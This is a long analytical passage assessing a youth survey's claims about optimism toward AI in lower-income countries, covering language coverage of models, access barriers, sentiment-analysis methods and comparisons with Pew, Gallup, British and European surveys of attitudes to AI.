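Here *k* is a language's rank, *C* is a constant and α is how steeply the number of models falls with rank. Down to about rank 116, α is 0.89, so a language at rank 100 has about 46% fewer models than one at rank 50. Beyond that rank, α is 1.69, and doubling the rank cuts the number of models by 69%. Nearly all the languages in the top 116 or so are official languages of a state or an international body. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kuanyama in Angola and Namibia, gained about four a year on average.

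Among languages that have at least one model, the number of speakers explains only about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Igbo, with around 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria, has no more models than Breton, which about 200,000 people speak in France. Whether a language has a Bible translation also matters, as does the amount of translated text and recorded speech available to developers.

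Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that a model's presence on Hugging Face shows that somebody worked on a language, not that the model is good. Most respondents probably use commercial chatbots, and a company can train one on dozens of languages at once, so we can't tell from the number of Luganda models on the site how well Meta AI writes Luganda. However, they found the same concentration when they counted the tests researchers have built for each language. The concentration was even stronger when they left out multilingual models and datasets, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.910 to 0.966. The coefficient is 0 if every language has an equal share and close to 1 if a single language has everything.

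The team identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models even though the conditions for building more are in place. Volunteers and researchers are trying to fill such gaps. Members of Masakhane, a grassroots network for African languages, collect and label text in their own languages that developers can use to train and test models. Barford and her colleagues also mention QuechuaBase in Peru and "frugal AI", which needs less computing power and data.

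In the meantime, many people switch to English. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 96.2% of the conversations in which Nigerians asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 85.4% of those in which they mainly expressed feelings or reflections. In India the figures were 88.6% and 68.7%, although most of the difference comes from the topics people discussed. The Youth AI Survey's respondents could switch as well, since the form came only in European languages. A tool that writes bad Luganda is a nuisance for them but close to useless for a Ugandan who reads only Luganda.

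### Wider access and the inequality objection

Restless Development recommends that governments tie data prices to the local economy, make devices affordable, and create public Wi-Fi and free digital spaces. It also wants digital literacy programmes that teach people to check the information they get from AI. It argues that companies should lower internet and AI charges for people on low incomes and prioritise local languages.

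These measures solve different problems. Public Wi-Fi doesn't help someone whose phone can't run a chatbot, but a free centre with computers would. Cheaper data doesn't fix a weak signal. If only social media bundles got cheaper, many people would be left with whichever chatbot the app's owner has chosen. Uganda probably needs several of these measures at once. According to a Commonwealth study reported in Musoke's *Will Uganda's youth power the AI economy* (2026), gaps in infrastructure, skills and policy could leave the country behind.

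Joseph Liban, a Kenyan software engineer on the panel at the survey's launch, called AI "an inequality magnifier when access barriers persist", according to Restless Development. He was impressed by how keen young people are to teach themselves with AI, but argued that data costs still shut out millions.

This is right only if AI helps the people who use it. The survey's evidence on income is thin, with 14% earning directly from AI. The case for learning is more plausible, but it relies on people's own reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that chat histories don't show whether the answers students get are accurate or improve their results. They also raise the more hopeful possibility that ChatGPT gives students academic help they couldn't get elsewhere.

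Both could be true. A student in Nairobi with a phone and a data plan may catch up a little with a student in London who has a private tutor, while pulling further ahead of a neighbour who is offline. The survey provides some evidence about students like the one in Nairobi, but researchers would need to interview people in person to learn about the neighbour.

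## Reading the results on hopes and worries

Nearly 80% of respondents to the Youth AI Survey expect AI to give them better education and learning, but only half expect it to improve their employment and economic opportunities within the next five years. Many also worry about AI, and daily users worry most.

### Education and work

The nearly 80% figure covers all participants, according to the article that Stuff republished. For those from lower-income countries, Barford and her colleagues write only that "more than seven in ten" expect better education and learning opportunities in the near future.

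If both figures come from the same question, the difference between them matters a lot. Suppose 78% of all participants were hopeful about education, and 80% of participants came from lower-income countries. The percentage of hopeful people among everyone else would then be

(78 − 0.8 × *L*) / 0.2

where *L* is the percentage in lower-income countries. If *L* is 79, the rest come out at 74%, and young people in poorer countries are slightly more hopeful. If *L* is 76, the rest come out at 86%, and the contrast runs the other way. "More than seven in ten" fits both. The article has no UK figure for education, so the most hopeful result in the survey can't yet support a contrast with the West.

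The figure for work also covers all respondents, and it doesn't show what the other half expect. If most of them expect no change, the group is quite optimistic, but if most expect AI to make things worse, it is evenly split. Barford and her colleagues say that young people held broadly positive attitudes about AI's role in their future working lives in "almost every" lower-income country. That implies at least one exception, which they don't name.

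Between 32% and 50% of respondents, depending on the country, were concerned about how AI will affect their future income. A chart in the article is headed "How will your income be affected by AI?" If the percentages come from that question, they may count people who expect to lose income, which is much more serious than unease.

The same person can expect AI to bring both better opportunities and lower income. A freelance translator in Nairobi might use AI to find more clients but earn less per page, because those clients can now get a rough translation for free. She could truthfully give the hopeful answer about opportunities and the worried answer about income.

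People elsewhere have ranked their hopes in much the same way. In a survey of 28 countries, 77% of respondents expected AI to improve education and learning, 53% expected it to improve income and 47% employment, according to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022). That survey included rich countries such as France, Canada and the US, and was published months before ChatGPT's release. The questions and age groups differ, and opinion in rich countries may have become more negative since. Still, the Youth AI Survey's similar figure for education, nearly 80%, doesn't show that young Africans and South Asians are unusually hopeful.

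Education probably comes first because people can already see AI helping with it. Learning new skills was the respondents' most common use of AI, and a student can judge whether an explanation made sense. Whether AI gets her a job depends on employers, how many other applicants have the same tools, and whether there are jobs available.

### Social lives

The July claim covers social lives as well as work, but there is very little evidence for the part about social lives. The full report is titled *Work, study and leisure in the age of Artificial intelligence*, and at the launch Restless Development described "everyday lives" as one of the survey's subjects. But neither the charity's summary nor the article gives any figures on social life.

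The little evidence they do contain points the other way, if anything. A 26-year-old student in urban Zimbabwe told the researchers that relying on AI makes people lazy and that "families will be less connected", a comment Restless Development chose for its summary. Respondents were also more concerned about AI's effect on online safety and misinformation than on education and jobs. Young women use AI for social media more than young men do, but this doesn't show that they expect AI to improve their social lives.

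The 28-country survey also gives reason for caution about the claim on social lives. Only 50% of its respondents expected AI to improve personal and family relationships, 27 points fewer than expected it to improve education. People who are hopeful about AI in education are not necessarily hopeful about its effect on relationships. The full results may contain a strong finding on social lives, but without one the claim is unsupported.

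### How a written comment becomes a score

Some of the survey's comparisons between countries come from what Barford and her colleagues call "sentiment analysis". The term usually means using a computer program to judge whether a piece of writing is positive or negative. They don't name the program in the article, or say how many people wrote something for it to score. A typical analysis works like this:

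1. The researchers gather the written answers and remove empty ones. They may translate the rest into one language.
2. They feed each answer into a language model that has learned from many examples of positive, negative and neutral text. The model gives a probability for each label, such as 75% positive, 20% neutral and 5% negative.
3. They turn these probabilities into one number between −1 and 1. A simple way is to subtract the negative probability from the positive one, which here gives 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70.
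4. They average the numbers for each group, such as young women in Zambia, and compare the averages.

*Connecting the Unconnected* (2025) used a similar method for a survey of about 100 people on internet access in Kathmandu, Nepal. The model returned a label and a confidence value for each comment, and the researchers scaled the confidence value to a score from −1 to 1. They treated scores very close to 0 as neutral.

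This method handles mixed comments poorly. One respondent, a homemaker in urban Nepal, wrote, "AI is scary but helpful too." A model might rate this 45% positive, 40% negative and 15% neutral, for a score of 0.05. Somebody who wrote "I have no opinion" would also score about 0, so the score doesn't distinguish strong mixed feelings from indifference. *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs* (2026), a study of comments from a student survey, lists "hope tempered by skepticism" among the feelings that are hard to score without knowing something about the world. This is a problem because many people feel that way about AI.

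Very short answers can also be hard to classify. "Jobs" could be a hope or a fear, depending on the question, so a model given only the answer can't reliably distinguish the two. Many people also type a few meaningless words just to get to the next page. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three language models on German answers about why people take part in surveys, and found that such replies caused problems for the models. The models in that study sorted answers by topic rather than mood, but a model that scores mood would receive the same kinds of replies.

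Language also affects how hopeful an answer sounds. Many respondents in Angola probably wrote in Portuguese, while most people in the other main countries probably wrote in English, which is a second or third language for many of them. Translation can lose a joke or make a mild complaint sound harsher. Even without translation, someone writing in a second language may choose plain words such as "very good", while a British respondent might write "not bad, I suppose" and mean roughly the same.

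*Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) compared several models with human readers on texts about government topics in South African languages. GPT-4 was the most accurate, with error rates of 6.5% to 10.9% depending on the topic, and GPT-3.5 had an overall error rate of 12.5%. Both models are old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

Whether a 10% error rate matters depends on which comments the model misreads. Suppose 70% of comments in one country and 50% in another are truly positive, and the rest are negative. If the model misreads a random tenth of all comments, the results will show 66% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the ranking is right. Now suppose 70% are truly positive in both countries, and the model misreads a tenth of the positive comments in Tanzania but a fifth of them in the UK, because of British understatement.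 The results will show 63% and 56%, a gap of 7 points between two equally positive groups. Researchers can check for this by having people score a sample of comments from each country by hand.

The choice of model could also make comparisons over time unreliable. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* warns that researchers may not be able to reproduce their results in later waves of a survey unless they run the model on their own machines, because companies change and withdraw their models. If the partners go ahead with a second wave of the Youth AI Survey, they should rescore the 2026 comments with whatever model they use then, so that a difference between models isn't mistaken for a change in young adults' hopes and worries.

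### Tanzania, Zambia and young men in the UK

The scores were most positive in Tanzania and Zambia, and young women there were even more positive than young men. In the UK, young men felt more negative about AI and work than their peers in other countries.

The Tanzanian result fits respondents' wide use of AI and the large effect they said it had on their work and income. It may also partly reflect who took part. Fewer young people finish high school in Tanzania than in Zambia, so the Tanzanian respondents may be an unusually fortunate group. That explanation works less well for Zambia, so the Zambian score is more interesting.

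The result on young men in the UK is the most useful one in the article for judging the claim. It directly compares a Western group with young people elsewhere, using the same questionnaire, on one of the two subjects the claim covers. But it covers only men in one Western country, and it may come from a few dozen written comments. Barford and her colleagues don't say whether young women in the UK were also more negative about work than women elsewhere. If they were, it would be odd not to mention it, so perhaps the contrast with the West holds for men and is weak or absent for women.

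### What respondents worry about

Restless Development reports that the most prominent worries were about who owns people's data, the power of AI companies, misinformation and the environment. Respondents also worried about the welfare of AI workers, presumably the people who label data and filter out harmful material to train AI models.

Except for misinformation, these worries are mostly about how companies build and run AI, not whether it works. Someone can find a chatbot excellent for learning accounting and still object to the company keeping her conversations. In the written comments, a 21-year-old student in rural Uganda said that AI is "making us dumb", and others called the tools "Americanised" because they follow Western norms and miss local nuance.

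The respondents' concerns overlap with debates in richer countries about job losses, misinformation and mental health, although Barford and her colleagues contrast the two and the emphasis does differ. Respondents also list misinformation as a worry, and in every country for which the article's range holds, about a third or more worry about their income.

Another reason the level of worry is hard to interpret is that Restless Development's invitation asked whether people were worried about AI's future. This put the idea of worry into everyone's mind before they reached the form, and may also have attracted worried people. The ranking of the worries is probably more reliable than their level, because the only specific worry the invitation mentioned was AI "taking over the world".

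In most of the ten countries, young women expressed more concern about AI than young men, and data ownership was their biggest concern. This is compatible with the positive scores of women in Tanzania and Zambia, because those two countries may be exceptions, or the women there may be both more hopeful and more worried than the men.

The widest published gap between women and men comes from the UK, where 68% of young women and 29% of young men were strongly concerned about data ownership. The article gives no group sizes. In a random sample, the margin of error for the gap would be about 14 points with 85 women and 85 men, and about 23 points with 30 of each. Chance alone could plausibly produce a 39-point gap only if each group had about ten people.

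The difference is probably real among the people who answered, but a repeat of the survey would probably find a smaller one. With eleven countries and several worries, the researchers had dozens of gaps between women and men to choose from, and the widest of many gaps is usually wide partly by luck. The figures also count only strong concern. If many of the men were somewhat concerned, the two groups are closer than 68% and 29% make them appear.

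Young men in the UK were more negative than their peers abroad about AI and work, but most were not strongly concerned about who owns their data, so a single scale from optimist to pessimist doesn't describe them well.

### Do daily users worry more because they use AI?

Respondents who used AI more often seemed more worried. Daily users were the most concerned about data ownership and company power, and worry about the environment and AI workers also rose with use. Restless Development explains that frequent use exposes people to risks and warnings they would not otherwise know about.

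Using AI could plausibly make people more worried about it. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case has firsthand experience of AI misinformation that a non-user lacks, and people rarely think about who owns their chat history until they have one. But the same pattern could appear even if using AI had no effect on worry.

Pooling countries that differ in both AI use and worry could cause this. For example, two countries might have 100 respondents each. In country A, 80 people use AI daily, and 60% of both daily users and others worry about it. In country B, 20 people use AI daily, and 30% of both groups worry.

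| | Daily users who worry | Other respondents who worry |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Country B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both countries pooled | 54 of 100 (54%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

Within each country, daily users worry exactly as much as everyone else. In the pooled figures, they worry 18 points more because most daily users live in the country where people worry more.

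Comparing daily users with other people within each country, then averaging the differences, would rule this out. In the example, both differences are zero, so the average is zero. The researchers have the data to make this comparison. Use differs between the surveyed countries, but neither the article nor the summary reports worry by country, so it is unclear whether people in high-use countries also worry more.

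The same thing can happen with any trait linked to both use and worry. Education is the obvious candidate, since a law student is more likely than a market trader both to use AI every day and to have heard of data ownership. Gender should work against the pattern. Men use AI more for most purposes and women worry more, so combining their answers should make heavy users look less worried. The pattern appeared anyway, which suggests that it has another cause.

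Part of the gap could also arise because more non-users than users have no opinion. Suppose 10% of daily users and 40% of non-users have no view on AI, and half of the rest in each group are worried. Then 45% of daily users and 30% of non-users will say they are worried. In UNICEF's surveys, most of the children who couldn't say whether AI worried them had never used it. If so, using AI might lead people to form opinions without making those opinions gloomier.

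Or worry might lead to use. Someone who fears losing his job to AI has a good reason to practise with it every evening.

Mental health was the only subject on which non-users worried slightly more than daily users. This is some evidence that daily users don't just agree with every worry they are asked about. Perhaps people who fear for their mental health avoid chatbots, or perhaps daily users have decided from experience that chatbots don't harm them. But at most about 280 of the 1,864 respondents were non-users, and probably far fewer, so a slight difference could easily be due to chance.

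This finding and the 25-country survey by Pew Research Center can both be correct, although they seem to clash. In Pew's survey, people who use the internet less often were more likely to be mainly concerned. But internet use is not the same as AI use, and Pew asked which feeling was stronger, while the Youth AI Survey's results are about particular worries. A heavy user could have both more worries and more excitement than her neighbour, with the excitement still stronger.

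If using AI makes people worry, then cheaper data and better phones will make young adults in Uganda and Zambia more worried, which may reduce the contrast with the West. If the pattern comes from pooling or education, there is no reason to expect that.

### Who should set the rules

Barford and her colleagues report that respondents "overwhelmingly" agreed that governments, not technology companies, should set the rules on AI regulation and privacy, but they give no percentage. Most respondents also saw AI safety as a problem of governance more than of technology. Restless Development reported at the launch that respondents' strongest demand was for better governance, privacy protection and stronger regulation, rather than limits on access to AI.

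We'd expect people who want to keep using AI to support regulating it. That support also fits their worries, since laws can address data ownership and company power, at least in principle.

However, someone who thinks her government is incompetent may still prefer it to a company she can't vote out. Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's survey, 89% of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 22% in Greece, according to IT-Online, a South African technology news site. Indian respondents may therefore have preferred governments because they trust them. Respondents in the other nine countries may have done so for the same reason, or because they thought governments were the less bad option.

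Young people in small countries may want their own governments in charge of an industry that mostly answers to governments they don't trust. Most of the well-known chatbots come from American companies, and a law in Sierra Leone has limited force over a company in California. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of only 37% of adults trust the US to regulate AI effectively, and 27% trust China.

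Restless Development recommends that governments write rules suited to their own circumstances, covering data protection, online security and environmental harm. It wants companies to prevent social, employment and environmental harms, and to develop ethical AI tools that tackle the lack of jobs. Titiksha Vashist, who co-founded the Pranava Institute, a research organisation in New Delhi, argued at the launch that policymakers should let young people help shape the rules instead of defaulting to restrictions. She also complained that efforts to involve young people are too often symbolic, with young people consulted after the decision has been made.

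### Hopeful and worried at once

Some respondents must have been both hopeful and worried. If 78% of people in a country expect AI to improve their education and 40% worry about their income, the two groups add up to 118%, so at least 18% of people belong to both. If the two feelings were unrelated, about 31% would. For work alone, there may be no overlap. If 50% are hopeful about opportunities and 40% worry about income, anywhere from none to all of the worried people could also be hopeful.

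Young adults can consistently be both hopeful and worried about AI. Their hopes are mostly about what they can do with AI themselves, such as learning to code or writing a better application, while many of their worries are about what others will do with it, including employers, companies and people who spread lies. Regular use can strengthen both, because a student who relies more on a chatbot gains more from it and also has more to lose if the company raises its price or sells her data.

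Mixed feelings about AI are common in other surveys too. Across the 25 countries Pew Research Center surveyed, a median of 42% of adults were equally concerned and excited about AI, compared with 34% who were more concerned and 16% who were more excited. In June 2026, 37% of American adults were equally concerned and excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

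How a survey counts people who are both hopeful and worried about AI depends on what it asks. If it asks about hopes and worries separately, a Kenyan student who loves learning with AI but distrusts the companies counts as both hopeful and worried. If it asks which feeling is stronger, she falls in the middle and counts as neither. A British student with the same views could therefore look much less optimistic than she does, just because he answered the second kind of question.

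## Comparing with what young people in richer countries say

Young Americans have become much gloomier about AI since 2024, so the contrast that Barford and her colleagues draw looks strong in the US. It looks much weaker in Britain and continental Europe, where young people's answers about their own work are often close to those in the Youth AI Survey.

### What the authors compared with

Barford and her colleagues had two sources of Western opinion: the UK respondents in their own survey and the Time article they link to. The UK respondents answered the same questions in the same three weeks, so in principle they are the best comparison available. But neither their article nor the charity's summary gives the share of UK respondents who expect AI to improve their education or job prospects, and the claim depends on figures like these.

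TIME's October 2024 article describes a poll of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 18, which YouGov carried out that July and August with the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group. Of those polled, 80% thought it important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI, slightly more than said the same about social inequality (78%) or climate change (77%). More than half (59%) worried about misinformation, and 47% worried that advanced AI could escape human control.

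This poll can't support the comparison. Only its 18-year-olds were old enough for the Youth AI Survey, and its answers were collected about 19 months earlier. More importantly, none of the results TIME reports is about whether AI will improve anyone's work or social life. The closest is that nearly two-thirds of the teenagers consider AI when they plan their careers, but that could include both someone who wants to become an AI engineer and someone who has given up on becoming a translator. The teenagers also split almost evenly over whether befriending an AI is acceptable, which doesn't show whether they expect AI to improve their friendships.

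The American teenagers in the poll wanted lawmakers to act on AI's risks, and respondents to the Youth AI Survey also overwhelmingly wanted governments to set the rules. Most of the teenagers (57%) were in favour of AI-generated art, film and music, while 26% were against.

### Young Americans since 2021

Newer American surveys support the authors' claim better than the article they cited. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, three months after the Youth AI Survey ended. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 55% of those aged 18 to 29 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 11% were more excited than concerned. Most of the rest were equally concerned and excited.

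| US adults aged 18 to 29 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| More excited than concerned | 25% | 19% | 17% | 19% | 14% | 11% |

Concerned young adults outnumbered excited ones by 6 percentage points in 2021, 20 in 2024 and 44 in 2026. The 2021 figures are slightly less comparable with the rest because Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" that year, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

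Among Americans aged 50 to 64, by contrast, concern peaked at 59% in 2023 and fell to 47% in 2026, below the level among the under-30s. Young adults' recent pessimism therefore does not just reflect a national trend.

Pew's margin of error was 1.8 points for all adults and is wider for those under 30. If 500 people under 30 took part, the margin would be about 4.4 points for one survey and 6.2 points for the change between two surveys of that size. The 8-point rise in concern since 2025 is therefore probably real, and the 16-point rise since 2024 almost certainly is.

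Most young Americans also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's survey, 73% of them thought it would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted with Bentley University, in which 75% of adults aged 18 to 29 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 62% a year earlier. Only 5% expected it to increase them. In the same survey, 47% of this age group said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, and 41% did not trust businesses at all to use it responsibly.

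For *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup, the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures asked more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 how AI makes them feel. 22% said it makes them excited, down 14 points in a year, and 18% said it makes them hopeful, down 9 points. Anger rose 9 points to 31%, while anxiety held steady at 42%. The most common feeling was curiosity, at 49%.

Some of the contrast with the Youth AI Survey could come from how much each group uses AI. In Gallup's survey 22% use it daily, compared with 64.4% in the Youth AI Survey, and daily users are more positive than others: 38% of them are hopeful and 44% are excited. These figures imply that about 12.4% of everyone else is hopeful. If 64.4% of young Americans used AI daily, and daily users and others each felt as they do now, the share who are hopeful would be

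0.644 × 38% + 0.356 × 12.4% = 29%

The same calculation gives 34% for excitement. Matching the two groups on daily use raises both figures by 11 or 12 points, but most young Americans would still be neither hopeful nor excited. This makes the contrast with the US more believable, although people who started using AI daily might not come to feel the way current daily users do.

Gallup's daily users were also less anxious (28% against 60%) and less angry (18% against 59%) than people who never use AI. In the Youth AI Survey, daily users were more worried than non-users, but their worries were about particular problems such as data ownership, while Gallup asked about general feelings. The non-users in the two surveys may also differ, because data costs are probably less of an obstacle in the US.

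Young Americans have mixed views about AI's effect on learning. In Gallup's survey, 46% agreed that AI can speed up learning, down 7 points in a year, but eight in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will make learning more difficult. The second question was about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", wording that hints at a trade-off and may have encouraged pessimistic answers. Among those with jobs, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier, and 15% said the benefits outweigh the risks.

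### Young people and students in Britain

*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a British study from King's College London, shows how much the comparison depends on the question. The polling company Opinium surveyed 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 and 1,000 university students for it in April 2026, the month after the Youth AI Survey. The researchers weighted the young people's answers by age, gender, region, ethnicity, work status and education, so the results probably represent young Britons much better than the Youth AI Survey's UK group does.

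Young Britons answered questions about the economy much as young Americans did. Of the Britons, 69% worried about how job losses from AI would affect the economy, and 56% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Only 22% expected it to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. Students were more divided, with 55% expecting widespread unemployment and 33% expecting no net loss of jobs.

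On questions about opportunities, young Britons answered more like respondents to the Youth AI Survey, half of whom expect AI to improve their employment and economic opportunities. In the King's College London study, 46% of young people and 56% of students were excited about new job opportunities created by AI. Among students, 60% of men and 51% of women agreed that "AI will improve my work", though some may have taken "work" to mean their coursework.

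Students are a reasonable comparison group because most respondents to the Youth AI Survey had finished high school or university. The questions are too different to show which group is more hopeful about its own work, but these figures give no sign of a wide gap.

In the Youth AI Survey, young men in the UK, but apparently not young women, felt more negative about AI and work than their peers abroad. That looks odd beside the King's study, in which male students were more positive than female students about AI's effect on their work, their lives, the UK and humanity. For example, 57% of men and 40% of women said AI will improve their lives. If young British men were unusually negative by international standards, we'd expect young British women to be even more negative. Perhaps the British men who answered the Youth AI Survey were more sceptical than most.

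British students do worry about their own futures, however. According to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 30% would choose a different degree subject given the growth of AI, and 12% would not go to university at all. Many also share the Ugandan student's worry that AI is making people dumb. Among female students, 46% said AI tools were making them worse at thinking for themselves, as did 28% of male students.

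### Continental Europe

Young adults in continental Europe seem less worried about AI's impact on their future careers than those in English-speaking countries. In a YouGov survey of nine Western countries in August 2025, between 23% and 38% of people aged 18 to 29 were worried in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, compared with 40% to 49% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the US.

In the Youth AI Survey, between 32% and 50% of respondents in each country were concerned about AI's effect on their future income. So young adults in the five continental countries were, if anything, less worried about their own prospects than those in the ten countries, and young adults in the English-speaking countries were about as worried. A reader of the July article would expect young adults in the ten countries to be less worried than the others.

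YouGov's panel members are self-selected too, but they didn't sign up to answer questions about AI in particular, so strong feelings about it should distort these results less.

Western countries also differ a lot from each other, so British and American opinion doesn't represent the West as a whole. Among adults of all ages, 37% of Spaniards told YouGov they had a positive attitude towards AI and 21% a negative one. In Britain and the US, 25% had a favourable view and 38% to 39% an unfavourable one.

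A survey of European teenagers gives more support for the contrast. Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026), in *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*, report on 539 people aged 12 to 17 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, whom YouGov recruited through their parents in April 2026. Half said AI programs will have a positive impact on their learning, while nearly 80% of Youth AI Survey respondents expect better education. On work, 13% said AI will make finding a job easier, 25% said it will make finding one harder, and 44% expected no difference.

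These teenagers sound less hopeful than the Youth AI Survey's respondents on both subjects, but they are all too young to have taken part in it, and most have probably never looked for a full-time job. It is also hard to place a country on one scale. Spanish teenagers, for example, were the most positive of the four groups about AI's long-term effect on society but also the most worried about their own economic future because of AI, at 48%, compared with 18% in Denmark.

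Young Europeans who are older than these teenagers and looking for work may be more hopeful. According to INCO, 47% of 748 young jobseekers across Europe believe AI will boost their career prospects, and about a fifth fear it could harm them. The 47% is close to the half found in the Youth AI Survey, but INCO describes its figures as based on "estimated responses", so they deserve little weight.

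### Which questions are alike

The table compares the Youth AI Survey's results with answers to the most similar questions asked in richer countries. The matches are approximate because the July article gives the subjects of the survey's questions and some chart headings, but not the questions' full wording.

| Youth AI Survey | Question in a richer country | Answer there | How similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
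| Uses AI every day: 64.4% | How often do you use AI in your daily life? (Gallup, US, ages 14–29) | 22% daily | Very |
| Expects better education and learning: nearly 80% | Will AI programs affect your learning positively or negatively? (Della Volpe and colleagues, four EU countries, ages 12–17) | 50% positive | Fairly, but the ages differ |
| Expects better employment and economic opportunities within five years: half | Are you excited about new job opportunities from AI? (King's College London, Britain, ages 16–29) | 46% excited | Fairly |
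| Concerned about effect on future income: 32% to 50% per country | Are you worried about AI's impact on your future career? (YouGov, nine countries, ages 18–29) | 23% to 49% worried | Fairly |
| No published equivalent | Will AI lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over 20 years? (McClain and Park, ages 18–29) | 73% fewer | Not similar |
| No published equivalent | Does AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? (McClain and Park, ages 18–29) | 55% more concerned, 11% more excited | Not similar |
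| No published equivalent | Does AI do more harm than good? (Gallup, US, ages 18–29) | 47% more harm | Not similar |

Most of the gloomiest Western figures come from questions least like those in the Youth AI Survey. Where the questions are fairly similar, the answers about work and income overlap, but those about education differ by nearly 30 points. That gap fits the general idea that young people in poorer countries are more hopeful, but the July claim is about work and social lives.

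A person can expect AI to improve their own education and also expect it to reduce employment in their country. For example, a nursing student in Leeds may find a chatbot a good tutor for anatomy and still think that local offices will hire fewer people because of AI.

The British data show that many people combine personal hope with economic worry. In the King's study, 68% of students were worried about the economic impact of job losses, so at least 24% were both worried about that and excited about new job opportunities.

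The American forecasts about jobs would support the July claim only if young adults in the ten countries were more hopeful about jobs in their own countries. Neither the article nor the charity's summary reports what respondents expect to happen to employment there. Young Kenyans might be as likely as young Americans to expect AI to destroy jobs in their country, while still hoping to get ahead by using it themselves.

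## Testing the claim against larger international surveys

In most of the large surveys from 2026, adults in poorer countries felt better about AI than adults in the West. The results were much less consistent on work, which is half of the July claim. In the survey covering the most countries, people in poorer countries worried more than people in richer ones about losing their own jobs to AI.

### Pew's survey of 37 countries

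The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The fieldwork overlapped with the Youth AI Survey, which ran for three weeks in March. Pew's international surveys use national samples and cover many subjects, so people can't join because they like or fear AI.

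*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) compares opinions by age and between high-income and middle-income countries. The income comparison leaves out low-income countries, such as Sierra Leone and Uganda.

In nearly every country, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. This view was more common in high-income than in middle-income countries (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The country figures come from a summary by the Russian news agency АПН, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). The share expecting job losses was highest in Australia and South Korea (76% each), followed by the US (71%), Greece (68%), Canada and Britain (61% each) and France (60%). Nigeria was the only country where more people expected job growth than job loss (27% to 26%).

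That one-point lead is too small to mean much, because the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.5 points if Pew interviewed 1,000 Nigerians. But the gap between Nigeria's 26% and America's 71% is far too large to be due to chance.

Pew also asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, and a country's income predicts the answers to this question less well. Concern was most common in Australia (53%), the US and Brazil (52% each) and Canada (50%). Brazil is an upper-middle-income country, which puts it in the group that the July article calls optimistic. More people were excited than concerned in Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh, but also in two rich countries, Israel and South Korea.

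South Korea also shows that people's forecasts about jobs are a poor guide to their general feelings about AI. South Koreans were among the most likely to expect job losses, yet more of them were excited than concerned. A poll that asked only about jobs would therefore make them look much more pessimistic than one that asked only about excitement.

In all 37 countries, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it. Pakistanis were the most hopeful, with 24% expecting the gap to narrow. In South Korea, 54% expected it to widen, compared with 52% in Australia and 46% in the US. The News International reports that people in richer countries generally worried more about AI increasing inequality.

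### What unsure answers do

A low share of pessimists can mean that people are optimistic, or that many of them have no opinion. Suppose that 30% of people in country A and 60% in country B expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but 40% in A and only 10% in B are unsure. Among people with an opinion, 50% in A and 67% in B expect fewer jobs, so the gap between the countries shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 17.

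| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Expects fewer jobs | 30% | 60% |
| Expects more jobs or no change | 30% | 30% |
| Unsure | 40% | 10% |
| Expects fewer jobs, among people with a view | 30 / 60 = 50% | 60 / 90 = 67% |

The gap between the two countries is 30 points among all respondents, but 17 points among those who gave an opinion. If everyone who was unsure came to expect job losses, the share expecting them would be 70% in both countries.

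The second row matters most for the July claim, which is about optimism. Exactly as many people in A as in B expect AI to leave jobs unharmed. A newspaper could truthfully report that people in A are half as pessimistic as people in B, but not that they are more optimistic.

Nigeria is a real case of this kind. There, 27% expected more jobs, 26% expected fewer, and the other 47% gave neither answer. In the American version of the question, people could also say that AI "will not make much difference" or that they were not sure, according to the Pew Research Center. If Nigerians had the same options, some of the 47% expect no change and the rest have no view. Nigerians would be as pessimistic as Americans only if nearly all of that 47% leaned towards job losses, which is unlikely. So Nigerians are probably less pessimistic than Americans about jobs, but they can hardly be called hopeful when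 only about a quarter expect more jobs.

Bangladesh is more extreme. АПН lists it among the countries where more people are excited than concerned, but reports that 10% are excited. If fewer than 10% were mainly concerned, at least 80% were equally concerned and excited or gave no answer.

The Youth AI Survey probably reached too few unsure people. Half of its respondents expect better employment and economic opportunities, but the share could be well below half in a national sample, even with few pessimists, because more people would be unsure.

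### Young adults in Pew's countries

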